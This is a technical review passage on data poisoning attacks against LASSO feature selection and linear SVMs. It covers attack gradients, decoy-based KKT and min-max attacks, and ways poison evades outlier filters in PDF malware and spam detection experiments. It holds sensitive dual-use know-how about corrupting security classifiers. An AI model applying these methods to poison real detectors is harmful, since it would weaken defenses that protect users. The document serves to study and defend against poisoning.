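$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i x_i + \lambda r = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i = 0.$$

Differentiating both equations with respect to $x_c$ gives a linear system for the change in the weights and the bias:

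$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda v & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} x_c w^\top + e_c I \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the poisoned training set, $\mu$ is the average of $x_i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $v$ is the second derivative of the penalty, which is $I$ for ridge regression, $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net and zero for LASSO. The system comes from substituting the squared loss into the general formula $-H^{-1}B$. The term $x_c w^\top$ on the right-hand side appears because moving the point changes the model's error on it, and $e_c I$ appears because moving the point also changes how strongly that error affects the loss gradient for each weight.

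The chain rule then gives the attack gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_c} A = \left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j x_j + \lambda r\right) + \left(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j,$$

where both sums run over the clean examples only. Jagielski and colleagues later reused this gradient for regression.

For ridge regression, $r$ is simply $w$. For LASSO, the component $r_j$ is $+1$ if the weight is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. If the weight is zero, the penalty has a corner there, and any value between $-1$ and $+1$ is a legitimate slope, called a subgradient. An attacker who had to try every combination of values would face an enormous search. Xiao and colleagues avoid it by rearranging the first optimality condition, which leaves only one possible value:

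$$r = -\frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i x_i.$$

### Features with zero weight

Fixing $r$ at the current solution settles its value but not how it changes when the poisoning point moves. The printed system sets $v$ to zero for LASSO across all features, which amounts to holding every component of $r$ constant. That is correct for a feature with a nonzero weight, because $r_j$ stays at $+1$ or $-1$ until the weight reaches zero. It is wrong for a feature at zero, where the weight stays put and $r_j$ changes. Such a feature stays out of the model as long as

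$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i x_{ij}\right| < \lambda,$$

that is, as long as its values do not line up closely enough with the model's errors.

The correct derivative uses only the active set $S$, the features with nonzero weights:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma_{SS} & \mu_S \\ \mu_S^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w_S/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} x_{c,S}\, w^\top + e_c I_S \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_c} = 0 \;\text{ for } j \notin S.$$

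The subscript $S$ keeps only the rows for selected features, and for the elastic net the attacker adds $\lambda(1-\rho)$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma_{SS}$. With 20 selected features out of 114, the system shrinks from 115 equations to 21. The full matrix also has no inverse if a keyword never occurs in the training files, because that keyword's row in $\Sigma$ is all zeros.

Researchers who tune $\lambda$ by gradient descent need a similar derivative. Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization*, proved that the derivative of the LASSO weights with respect to $\lambda$ is zero outside the active set and solves a small linear system on it. *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) gives the corresponding algorithm for the elastic net. The derivative is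 undefined only at the points where a feature enters or leaves the model. According to *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011), for almost every set of training responses, a small enough change in the responses does not change the active set.

A small example shows the difference between the two systems. Four clean points lie at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each labeled with its first feature. The learner is LASSO with $\lambda = 0.1$ and no bias. On the clean data it finds the weights $(0.9, 0)$, so it discards the second feature, which is unrelated to the label. The attacker adds a point at $(0, h)$ with label $+1$ and tries different values of $h$.

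| Height $h$ | Weight of the second feature | True rate of change | Rate from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Below a height of 0.5, moving the point up or down doesn't change the model, so the correct derivative is zero. Above 0.5, the feature is active and the two systems give the same result.

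The correct derivative is poorly suited to disturbing feature selection because it is zero for every coordinate of the poisoning point that belongs to an unselected feature. An attacker who follows it changes only the selected features' coordinates, and new features enter only as a by-product. The full system gives the wrong derivative below 0.5, but that derivative points upward, toward the height at which the second feature enters. An attacker who accepts a step only when $A$ rises would reject this step on its own, since $A$ stays flat until the feature enters. In a real attack, the same step also moves the selected features' coordinates, which can raise $A$ enough for the attacker to accept the whole step. The mistake may therefore have helped the attack on LASSO's feature selection, although nobody seems to have compared the two versions.

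### Running the attack

The attack follows the usual loop of training and gradient steps, updating the poisoning points one at a time in a cycle. For each update, the attacker takes a full step along the gradient and projects the result back onto the feasible box. The line from the old point to the projected one stays inside the box. A line search tries the full distance along this line, then smaller and smaller fractions of it, until the objective improves by enough.

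Cycling gives the attacker more freedom than a greedy attack, which adds points one at a time and never revisits them. It also takes more computation, since a pass over 75 points requires at least 75 rounds of training plus the trials in the line search. Starting each round from the previous solution speeds up training.

The line search printed in the paper accepts a step when $A$ has decreased enough, which is the test for a minimization problem. The attacker is maximizing $A$, so an implementation has to reverse the inequality and the sign of the improvement term.

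Many features can take only certain values. The number of times a keyword appears in a PDF file, for example, must be a whole number. For such features, Xiao and colleagues use the gradient to guide a search. The attacker changes the features with the largest absolute gradient one at a time, each to the next permitted value in the direction of the gradient. Each change produces a candidate, and the attacker moves to the one with the highest $A$, repeating the process until no candidate increases $A$.

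### Malware in PDF files

PDF files are well suited to carrying malware because they can contain JavaScript, Flash and even executable code. The format marks each embedded object with a keyword, and some detectors classify files by counting these keywords. Xiao and colleagues gathered 5,993 malicious PDFs from the Contagio collection and 5,951 benign ones from the web. They extracted 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files in chronological order and used each keyword as a feature.

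They capped every keyword count at 20 and divided it by 20, so all the features lay between 0 and 1. This range is the feasible box for the attack. Without the cap, an attacker could put a keyword in a file thousands of times and change the model almost arbitrarily. The cap did not make the clean model less accurate.

From the remaining files they drew five random pairs of a 300-file training set and a 5,000-file test set. They drew five more sets of 300 files as surrogate data for an attacker with limited knowledge. They set the elastic net's mixing share $\rho$ to 0.5 and chose the best $\lambda$ for each method. The attacker then inserted up to 75 poisoned files, a poisoning rate of 20%.

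On clean data all three methods made few errors. At a poisoning rate of 20%, LASSO's classification error rose from about 2% to 20%, or from roughly 100 misclassified test files to 1,000. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. The same number of random label flips, used as a baseline, did far less harm. The attacker with surrogate data did about as much damage as the one with the real training set.

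The poisoned samples in this experiment are lists of keyword counts. Xiao and colleagues do not describe building working PDFs from these lists or getting an anti-virus program to give the PDFs the intended labels. Adding a keyword to a file is probably easy, but removing one may break the file. An operator might also retune $\lambda$ after the poisoned samples arrive, which can change how much damage they do.

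### Kuncheva's stability index

Measuring the damage to feature selection requires comparing two sets of features. Counting the features they share is not enough, because random sets also overlap. Two sets of 30 features, picked independently at random from 114, share $30^2/114 \approx 7.9$ features on average.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a measure that corrects for this. She was studying methods that choose different features each time someone runs them on a different split of the data. For two sets of $k$ features out of $d$, with $s$ features in common, her index is

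$$I = \frac{s\,d - k^2}{k\,(d-k)}.$$

It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they overlap as much as two random sets would on average. With $d = 114$, $k = 30$ and 15 features in common, it is $(15 \cdot 114 - 900)/(30 \cdot 84) = 810/2520 \approx 0.32$.

| Features in common, out of 30 | Index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.005 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

Two feature sets that share half their features therefore score only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This score depends on the choice of measure. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) found many competing measures in the literature, each with its own justification. Gavin Brown also co-authored the 2015 attack.

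Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 and top 50 features selected with and without poisoning, and averaged the index over all pairs of runs. It fell quickly toward zero as the poison increased, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. In their abstract, they claim that poisoning less than 5% of the samples reduces LASSO to almost random choices. With 300 clean files, that means at most 15 poisoned files, since 15 make up 4.8% of the total and 16 would make up 5.1%. By that claim, 15 or fewer files were enough to leave only about eight of the original 30 keywords in LASSO's top 30, as many as a random draw would keep.

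The paper also concludes that the attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection, a stronger claim than the experiment supports. An index near zero means that the new selection is nearly unrelated to the old one, but not that the attacker chose the replacement keywords, which this attack was not designed to do.

A low index can also exaggerate the practical damage. When two keywords nearly always occur together, LASSO tends to keep only one, and a small change in the training data can make it switch to the other with little effect on its predictions. Ties may also lower the index. If LASSO keeps fewer than 30 keywords, the remaining places in its top 30 go to keywords with zero weight, in arbitrary order, and the index treats them as if the model had chosen them. This would happen without poisoning too, so the drop in the index under attack is better evidence of the attack's effect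 than the level it reaches.

### Why ridge held up better

Ridge was the most robust of the three methods, in both classification error and the stability of its features. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ridge keeps more features and spreads its weight more evenly among them, so each training point has less influence on the selection.

They explain LASSO's weakness in terms of bias and variance. Variance is the part of a model's error that depends on which training examples it happened to receive. Bias is the systematic part, which would remain even if one averaged the model over many training sets. LASSO keeps only a few features, which lowers variance but increases bias. Ordinary noise mostly causes variance, so LASSO handles it well. A poisoning attacker pushes every training set in the same direction, which adds bias, and LASSO has no protection against that. This would explain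 why the attack succeeds even though LASSO has a reputation for robustness, since that reputation is based on random noise.

The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it. Xiao and colleagues measured total error and feature stability, but did not split the error into bias and variance. That would have required training on many poisoned samples, averaging the predictions for each test file, and measuring the error that remained. They list this as future work. Each method also had its own best $\lambda$, so the type and strength of the penalty varied together, and the results don't show which one protected ridge. The gap was small and came from five runs on one data set.

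They also leave open how the ratio of training examples to features affects the attack. That ratio, 300 to 114 in their experiment, affects what the attacker needs to know.

### Adding or removing a chosen feature

An attacker may have a more specific goal than spoiling the model. Xiao and colleagues mention two examples but test neither. A spammer may want a filter to leave out the words the spammer uses most, and another attacker may want the learner to select features that are easy to disguise later.

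Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, developed an attack of this type. Their attacker does not insert any points. Instead, they alter the responses and features of the existing training examples, and the size of all the changes together must stay within a budget. The attacker decides which weights to promote, which to suppress and which to leave alone, and minimizes

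$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\,(\hat w_i - t_i)^2.$$

To suppress a weight, the attacker sets its target $t_i$ to 0 and makes $a_i$ positive, which rewards shrinking the weight. To promote a weight, the attacker also sets $t_i$ to 0 but makes $a_i$ negative, which rewards moving the weight away from zero. For every other weight, $t_i$ is the original value and $a_i$ is positive and usually larger, which keeps the weight near that value and makes the attack harder to notice.

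The attacker still has to differentiate the LASSO solution, corners included. Li and colleagues remove the corners by giving each weight a bound $u_i$ and replacing the absolute-value penalty with a smooth one. The learner's problem becomes

$$\min_{w,u}\; \lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i u_i - \frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log\big(u_i^2 - w_i^2\big),$$

where each row of $X$ is a training example and $y$ holds the responses. The logarithm keeps each weight between $-u_i$ and $u_i$, and as the constant $t$ grows, the solution approaches the LASSO solution. Because everything is now smooth, the optimality conditions have ordinary derivatives, and

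$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial y} = (X^\top X + D)^{-1}X^\top, \qquad D_{ii} = \frac{1}{t\,(u_i^2 + w_i^2)}.$$

As $t$ grows, $D_{ii}$ goes to zero for selected features and grows without limit for unselected ones, which forces their weights to zero and gives the active-set form in the limit. At any finite $t$, an unselected feature still has a small derivative, which is larger the closer the feature is to entering the model. The attacker can therefore tell which way to push a feature that LASSO has discarded, which the exact derivative does not show.

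In each round, the attacker solves the smooth problem, takes a gradient step, projects the altered data back to the budget and moves part of the way toward the projection. In a synthetic test with 30 examples and 50 features, an attack that altered only the responses suppressed one chosen weight, promoted another and left the rest almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues then used 60 gasoline samples, each with its octane rating and its light spectrum at 401 wavelengths. They trained LASSO on 80% of the samples and altered both ratings and spectra, aiming to suppress two important wavelengths, keep two others and promote the rest. Two wavelengths that previously had weights of zero entered the model. The share of variance explained on the test samples, $r^2$, fell from 0.979 to 0.694. There were only 12 test samples, so the second figure is rough.

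The method also works on versions of LASSO that select features in groups. In one example, which locates radio sources from the readings of 30 sensors, the attacker hid a real source and created a false one by changing only the readings. Li and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because the altered readings look like they contain ordinary noise. This is doubtful if the operator knows the sensors' usual noise level, because the attacker could change each reading by up to 1.5, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

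Another example uses a model that predicts temperatures in Brazil from six weather variables at 403 ocean locations. The clean model relied most on a location just off the Brazilian coast. The attacker suppressed that location and promoted another, and $r^2$ on the test months fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The poisoned model also gave a wrong explanation of Brazil's climate, which may do more harm than the extra prediction error if researchers use the model to understand the climate.

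These results are hard to compare with the PDF experiment. The attacker here needs full access to the stored data and can change every training example a little, so there is no poisoning rate. Li and colleagues also don't report a baseline of random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the optimization.

Researchers do not seem to have published a new poisoning attack on LASSO's feature selection in 2025 or 2026. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) builds on the literature around the 2015 attack but targets regression rather than feature selection. In *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues study a related defense. They train a sparse neural network on deliberately perturbed inputs and report that its feature selection became 6.3% more reproducible on ColoredMNIST, a set of colored digits. They perturb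 the inputs to make the model more robust and do not insert false examples, so the result does not show that the method would withstand poisoning.

### Attackers who cannot see the training data

Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that keeping training data secret sometimes protects LASSO against poisoning. In the PDF experiment, however, an attacker with surrogate data did as well as one with the real training set, which suggests that secrecy offered no protection there.

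They compare a data-aware attacker, who sees the training set before choosing the poison, with a data-oblivious attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution but not the particular examples the learner drew. Each may add $k$ rows of bounded size and succeeds if LASSO selects a different set of features than it would have without them. If row size were unbounded, a single row could have unlimited influence.

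According to their theorem, for any $k$ and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, such as 1% and 99%, there is a LASSO problem with normally distributed data in which the learner usually recovers the right features from clean data. In this problem, every data-oblivious attacker succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$, but some data-aware attacker succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$.

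The proof relies on what Deng and colleagues call an unstable feature, an irrelevant feature that LASSO rightly discards but that $k$ extra rows could bring into the model. Define

$$\alpha_i = \sum_{j} x_{ji}\,\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big),$$

which measures how closely feature $i$ lines up with what the model leaves unexplained. In their scaling, LASSO discards the feature as long as $|\alpha_i| < \lambda$. The attacker adds $k$ identical rows with a 1 in feature $i$, zeros everywhere else and a response of $+1$ or $-1$, whichever matches the sign of $\alpha_i$. Each row moves the total by 1, so $\lambda - |\alpha_i|$ rows are enough to bring in the feature.

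The attacker should therefore choose the feature with the largest $|\alpha_i|$. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 50 and that the $\alpha_i$ of 10,000 irrelevant features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A typical feature has an $|\alpha_i|$ of about 7, but the most extreme will reach about 40, and an attacker who sees the data can get it selected with about 10 rows. An attacker who does not see the data cannot tell which feature that is, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the most extreme in a new sample. They have to guess a feature and a sign, and would usually need 43 to 57 rows. Spreading the rows over many features doesn't help, since the limit on each row's size means the same total push is divided among them.

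Deng and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 300 examples and 500,000 features. They showed the attacker a random share of the examples, from none to all in steps of 5%, and counted the rows needed to bring in the feature that looked least stable. An attacker who saw no examples needed many more rows than one who saw them all. They found a similar pattern in two genetic data sets, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes, the other with 171 patients and 5,748 genes. Even an attacker who saw half of the data could not identify the most unstable gene. On MNIST digits, which have a higher signal-to-noise ratio, the number of rows needed fell much faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

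The theorem and the PDF experiment are compatible, even though the 2015 surrogate attacker is data-oblivious in the 2020 sense. The theorem guarantees only that some problem has a large gap, and the proof constructs one by adding irrelevant features until one of them is bound to be unstable by chance. The PDF data had only 114 features for 300 files, so such a feature was less likely to appear. In the example above, reducing the number of irrelevant features from 10,000 to 100 would lower the most extreme $|\alpha_i|$ from about 40 to about 27, and the informed attacker would need 23 rows instead of 10. The keywords also separated malicious from benign files well enough for a 2% error, so two samples of 300 files probably gave similar models, which would explain why poison tuned against one worked on the other.

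The attackers also had different aims and budgets. Deng and colleagues asked how few rows it takes to get a single feature selected, while Xiao and colleagues wanted to raise errors overall and measured changes to the whole set of features. An attacker with enough rows does not need to see the data. In the example with $\lambda = 50$, 100 rows are enough to get any feature selected, even with the wrong sign, because $|\alpha_i|$ is always below 50.

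Deng and colleagues also proved a gap for attacks on classification error, which seems to conflict more directly with the PDF results. With an injection ratio of $\varepsilon$, a data-aware attacker raises the error of a simple two-feature classifier in proportion to $\varepsilon$, whereas a data-oblivious attacker can raise it only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. But the theorem assumes that the true boundary between the classes points in a random direction unknown to the data-oblivious attacker. A modest surrogate sample would reveal that direction, and the 2015 attacker had such a sample and knew roughly which files were malicious.

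Deng and colleagues see the gap as a new reason to keep training data private, for example by having several parties train a model together using cryptographic methods that let each party see only its own data. Privacy would probably have done little to protect the PDF detector, since anyone can collect similar files from the web. It would help more in a study with 20,000 genes and fewer than 200 patients, because the attacker has to know which irrelevant gene happens to correlate with the disease in that particular sample.

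## Attacking a linear SVM protected by outlier filters

The attacks described so far assume that the learner trains on every example it receives. A defender can instead delete suspicious examples first, which researchers call data sanitization. This looks promising because the most harmful poisoning points often lie far from the genuine data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated the most damage that any attacker could do to a linear SVM behind such a filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented attacks that got past five filters. Both papers state the amount of poison as an injection ratio, measured relative to the clean data, so their 3% is a poisoning rate of 2.9% and their 30% is a poisoning rate of 23%.

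### Five outlier filters

Each filter scores every training example for how unusual it is and deletes the highest-scoring ones.

- The distance filter, also called the sphere or L2 filter, uses the distance from an example to the center of its class, which is the average of all examples with the same label.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class centers.
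- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, poison included, and deletes the examples with the highest loss.
- The nearest-neighbor filter uses the distance from an example to its fifth-nearest neighbor.
- The low-rank filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and deletes examples that lie far outside them.

The slab filter can catch outliers that the distance filter misses. With thousands of features, an example can be at an ordinary distance from its class center and still be extreme in the direction that separates the classes.

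### Bounding the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues began with an outlier filter that uses the true class centers, which a real defender would not know. The attacker cannot influence this filter, so an attack that succeeds against it should also concern real defenders.

Let $F$ be the set of points that pass the filter and $\epsilon$ the injection ratio. The attacker wants to maximize the model's loss on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this with a simpler quantity in three steps:

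1. They use the loss on the clean training data in place of the loss on new data. The two are close if the training set is large and the learner regularizes enough.
2. They add the loss on the poisoning points. A loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. They assume that the filter deletes no clean examples that matter to the model.

The attacker now maximizes the same quantity that the learner minimizes:

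$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{D_{\text{tr}}} \ell(w; x, y) + \sum_{D_p} \ell(w; x, y)\right].$$

If the learner had to choose $w$ first and the attacker could respond, the attacker would do at least as well. Swapping the order therefore gives an upper bound. The attacker's best response to a fixed $w$ is to put every poisoning point where the loss is highest, so

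$$M \le \min_w U(w), \qquad U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{D_{\text{tr}}} \ell(w; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(w; x, y).$$

Every $w$ gives a valid bound $U(w)$, and $U$ is convex because the learner's loss is convex, so gradient steps can find a nearly optimal $w$. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in $F$ with the highest loss under the current $w$, records $U(w)$, and takes a gradient step on the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the loss at that point. It runs for $\epsilon n$ rounds and keeps the smallest recorded $U(w)$, called $U^*$, as the bound.

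The points found, one per round, form an attack. The learner's total loss when trained on the clean data plus these points is a lower bound on $M$. The gap between this and the upper bound is at most the average regret, which is how much worse the sequence of models did per round than the best single model chosen in hindsight. For standard online-learning algorithms, average regret shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, so on a large data set the attack is nearly optimal for $M$.

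A one-feature case shows how the bound depends on the filter. Half of the clean examples lie at $x = 1$ with label $+1$ and half at $x = -1$ with label $-1$. The learner fits $f(x) = wx$ with the hinge loss and no bias or regularization penalty. The filter admits positive examples as far left as $-d$ and negative ones as far right as $d$. The injection ratio is 3%.

| Reach of the attacker, $d$ | Bound $U^*$ | Clean loss when all poison lies at $-d$ with label $+1$ | Clean error |
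|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 1.03 | 1.025 | 100% |

When $\epsilon d$ is below 1, which here means $d$ below about 33, the clean examples outweigh the poison, so the learner keeps $w = 1$ and has a high loss on the poisoning points. The bound is loose in this case, since it is above zero only because step 2 includes that loss. Once $d$ passes about 33, fitting the poison lowers the total loss, so $w$ turns negative, the model misclassifies every clean example, and the bound becomes tight.

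### Images resist and movie reviews do not

Steinhardt and colleagues combined the distance and slab filters, setting each threshold so that it would remove the most distant 30% of the clean data. Such strict filtering makes the assumption in step 3 less likely to hold. They tested a linear SVM on 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7 and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network.

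Even at an injection ratio of 30%, no attack tried raised the test error above 4% on either data set. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average loss also bounds the error. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. Gradient ascent on the location of the poison, as in the 2012 attack, did less damage than the new attack and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Label flips that passed the filter also did less damage than the new attack.

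Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB data set has 25,000 movie reviews, labeled positive or negative and described by counts of 89,527 different words. At an injection ratio of 3%, or 750 added reviews, the test error rose from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centers. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room without moving the classes further apart. For both IMDB and Enron, a data set of spam and legitimate email, the upper bound was far above what the attack achieved. Part of this gap exists because word counts must be whole numbers, and the bound does not include this constraint.

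A real defender must estimate the class centers from data that may contain poison. The attacker can place points that shift the estimated centers, which rotates the slab and lets in points that the original filter would have deleted. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that such an attack needs at most four distinct poisoning points, and that the problem of finding it depends only on the inner products among those points, the two clean class centers and the model. They could therefore optimize over a 7-by-7 matrix, which they did repeatedly for random divisions of the poison among the four points.

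| Data set | Class centers used by the filter | Injection ratio | Clean test error | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs. 7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 7 | Estimated with poison | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated with poison | 30% | 1% | 22% |

When the attacker can influence the filter, the attack is no longer guaranteed to nearly match the bound on the loss. At injection ratios up to 5%, however, the bounds stayed low for both image data sets. Subverting the filter required a large amount of poisoned data.

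### Why tight groups of points pass

Koh and colleagues kept the injection ratio at 3% or below. Their defender estimated everything from the poisoned data and deleted 5% of each class. They tested each of the five filters separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that stopped it best.

The filters fall into two kinds, according to how much a few points can change them. The centers used by the distance and slab filters barely move at these injection ratios, so the attacker treats these filters as fixed and keeps every poisoning point inside the region they accept. The other three are sensitive to small groups of points. An example with five identical copies is at distance zero from its fifth-nearest neighbor, so the nearest-neighbor filter does not flag it. If enough poison lies in one direction, the low-rank filter tends to include that direction in its model of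 normal data. The loss filter is also weaker against a group, because fitting many points in one place lowers the training loss more than fitting one stray point does.

An attacker can concentrate the poison at a few locations without reducing the damage. For a linear SVM, a poisoning point with positive hinge loss contributes $-yx$ to the gradient of the training loss. If two such points have the same label, replacing them with two copies of their midpoint leaves their total contribution unchanged, so the learner ends up with the same weights. The midpoint also has positive loss, and it passes the filter if the accepted region is convex. Repeating this replacement merges all the poison of each class into a single location. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one per class, are enough to reproduce any attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression, provided that the accepted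 region for each class is convex and stays fixed. The proof allows fractional numbers of copies.

A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

When features must be whole numbers, such as word counts, the attacker first finds the best location with fractional counts and then rounds each count up or down at random, so that its expected value stays the same. A count of 0.01 occasionally becomes 1, which can push an email outside the distance filter or raise its loss. Koh and colleagues therefore constrain the expected squared distance after rounding instead of the distance before it. They also repeat each rounded email two or three times to keep the poison concentrated.

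### The influence, KKT and min-max attacks

The influence attack follows the attack gradient, as in earlier work, and after each step moves the point to the nearest location that the distance and slab filters accept. It optimizes one location per class and fills the rest of the budget with copies. Koh and colleagues also smooth the corner of the hinge loss. The loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient computed from that derivative is unreliable for choosing where to move the point. Without the copies, the smoothing and the improved rounding, the attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%.

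The KKT attack begins with the result the attacker wants. The attacker adds copies of selected test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and trains a model on the mixture. This gives decoy weights $w_d$, which have a high test error but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for two points $x_+$ and $x_-$, with shares $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ of the poison, that make the decoy satisfy the learner's optimality conditions:

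$$\epsilon_+ x_+ - \epsilon_- x_- = g + \lambda w_d,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at $w_d$. The right-hand side is a known vector, so for fixed shares the attacker only has to solve a convex problem: bring the left-hand side as close to it as possible using points that pass the filters and do not lie beyond the margin. There is no second-derivative matrix to invert. On Enron the attacker tried 48 decoys and seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes. The learned weights did not have to match the decoy exactly, and aiming at an unattainable decoy sometimes worked better than reaching a modest one.

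The min-max attack improves on the 2017 method, which adds the highest-loss point in each round. At low injection ratios the learner often doesn't fit such points, as in the first two rows of the one-feature table, and the loss filter then deletes them. Against that filter, the older method reached only 10.0% error on Enron. Koh and colleagues therefore restrict the search to points with a low loss under the decoy weights. These points pull the model toward the decoy, and their loss is no longer high once the model is near it. The attack also extends to multiple classes, and with 3% poison it raised the error of a ten-digit MNIST classifier from 7.5% to 13.7%.

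### Test errors at 3% poison

Enron has 4,137 training emails, so 3% is about 124 added emails. The table shows the lowest test error across the five filters, which is the defender's best case.

| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

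The attackers in this table computed the filters once, from the clean data. When the influence attacker recomputed them as the poison changed, the error on Enron rose further, to 21% according to the paper's text and 23% according to one of its captions. With 1% poison, the same attack raised the error to 13%.

No filter protected either text data set. The nearest-neighbor and low-rank filters had almost no effect on the influence attack. The distance filter was essential, since without it the attacker could move a point arbitrarily far away. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points, and so did the loss filter on Enron.

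Flipping labels alone was a much weaker attack. Koh and colleagues adapted an existing label-flip attack so that it could copy test examples and flip their labels. At 3% poison, it raised the error on Enron by about 2 percentage points, even though the defender used only the distance filter.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test set, the loss function, the regularization strength and the filter thresholds. Koh and colleagues justify this by the usual security principle that a defense should not depend on secrecy. The influence attack chooses its step size by the error on the test examples, and the other two attacks build their decoys from those examples. Enron has only 1,035 test examples, so some of the measured damage may not carry over to other emails. The 2017 attack on IMDB, which reached 23% test error, placed its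 points using only the clean training data and the filter, so overfitting to the test set can't explain most of the damage there.

An attacker's wrong guesses about the learner mattered mainly when the defender used the loss filter. Koh and colleagues had the defender replace the hinge loss with the logistic loss, or stop training after one pass over the data. All three attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter removed much of the damage. An attacker who is unsure of the training procedure should therefore choose points with a lower loss than the filter seems to require, though this makes the attack somewhat less effective.

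The attacker also controls the labels and can choose any whole-number word counts. The resulting emails may contain no grammatical sentences, so a person reading them might notice something wrong, but nobody reads every message in a large training set.

### Why results differ between data sets

With 3% poisoned data, the influence attack had no appreciable effect on the MNIST digits and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%. Koh and colleagues suggested that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and less separation between the classes, but left the question open.

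In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, along with a newer one, on linear SVMs with no filter, at an injection ratio of 3%. The attacks performed similarly, but their effect varied widely between data sets. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points when the SVM separated 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron.

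Much of the safety that the 2017 certificates showed for the digits came from the data, since the digits resisted 3% poisoning even without a filter. Biggio and colleagues did far more damage to the same pair of digits in 2012, but they trained on only 100 images. On Enron the filters probably helped. The best attack in 2018 raised the error by about 21 points with filters, compared with more than 30 without them, though the two experiments differ in other ways. Suya and colleagues also criticize both earlier papers for generating some invalid poisoning points.

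For normally distributed data, they proved that a linear learner is robust if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poisoning points is small. The reach $d$ in the one-feature example corresponds to the size of that set. Low error on clean data is not a reliable sign of safety. Enron was still highly vulnerable after they removed the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary, while Adult, a standard data set with a much higher error on clean data, resisted all the attacks.

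### Later attacks and defenses

The newer attack in that comparison is the 2020 model-targeted poisoning attack by Suya and colleagues, which uses online learning to steer the learner toward chosen weights. Like the KKT attack, it needs a target, but it adds points one at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to fix their number in advance. It provably converges to any attainable target, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of points, so halving it takes four times as many.

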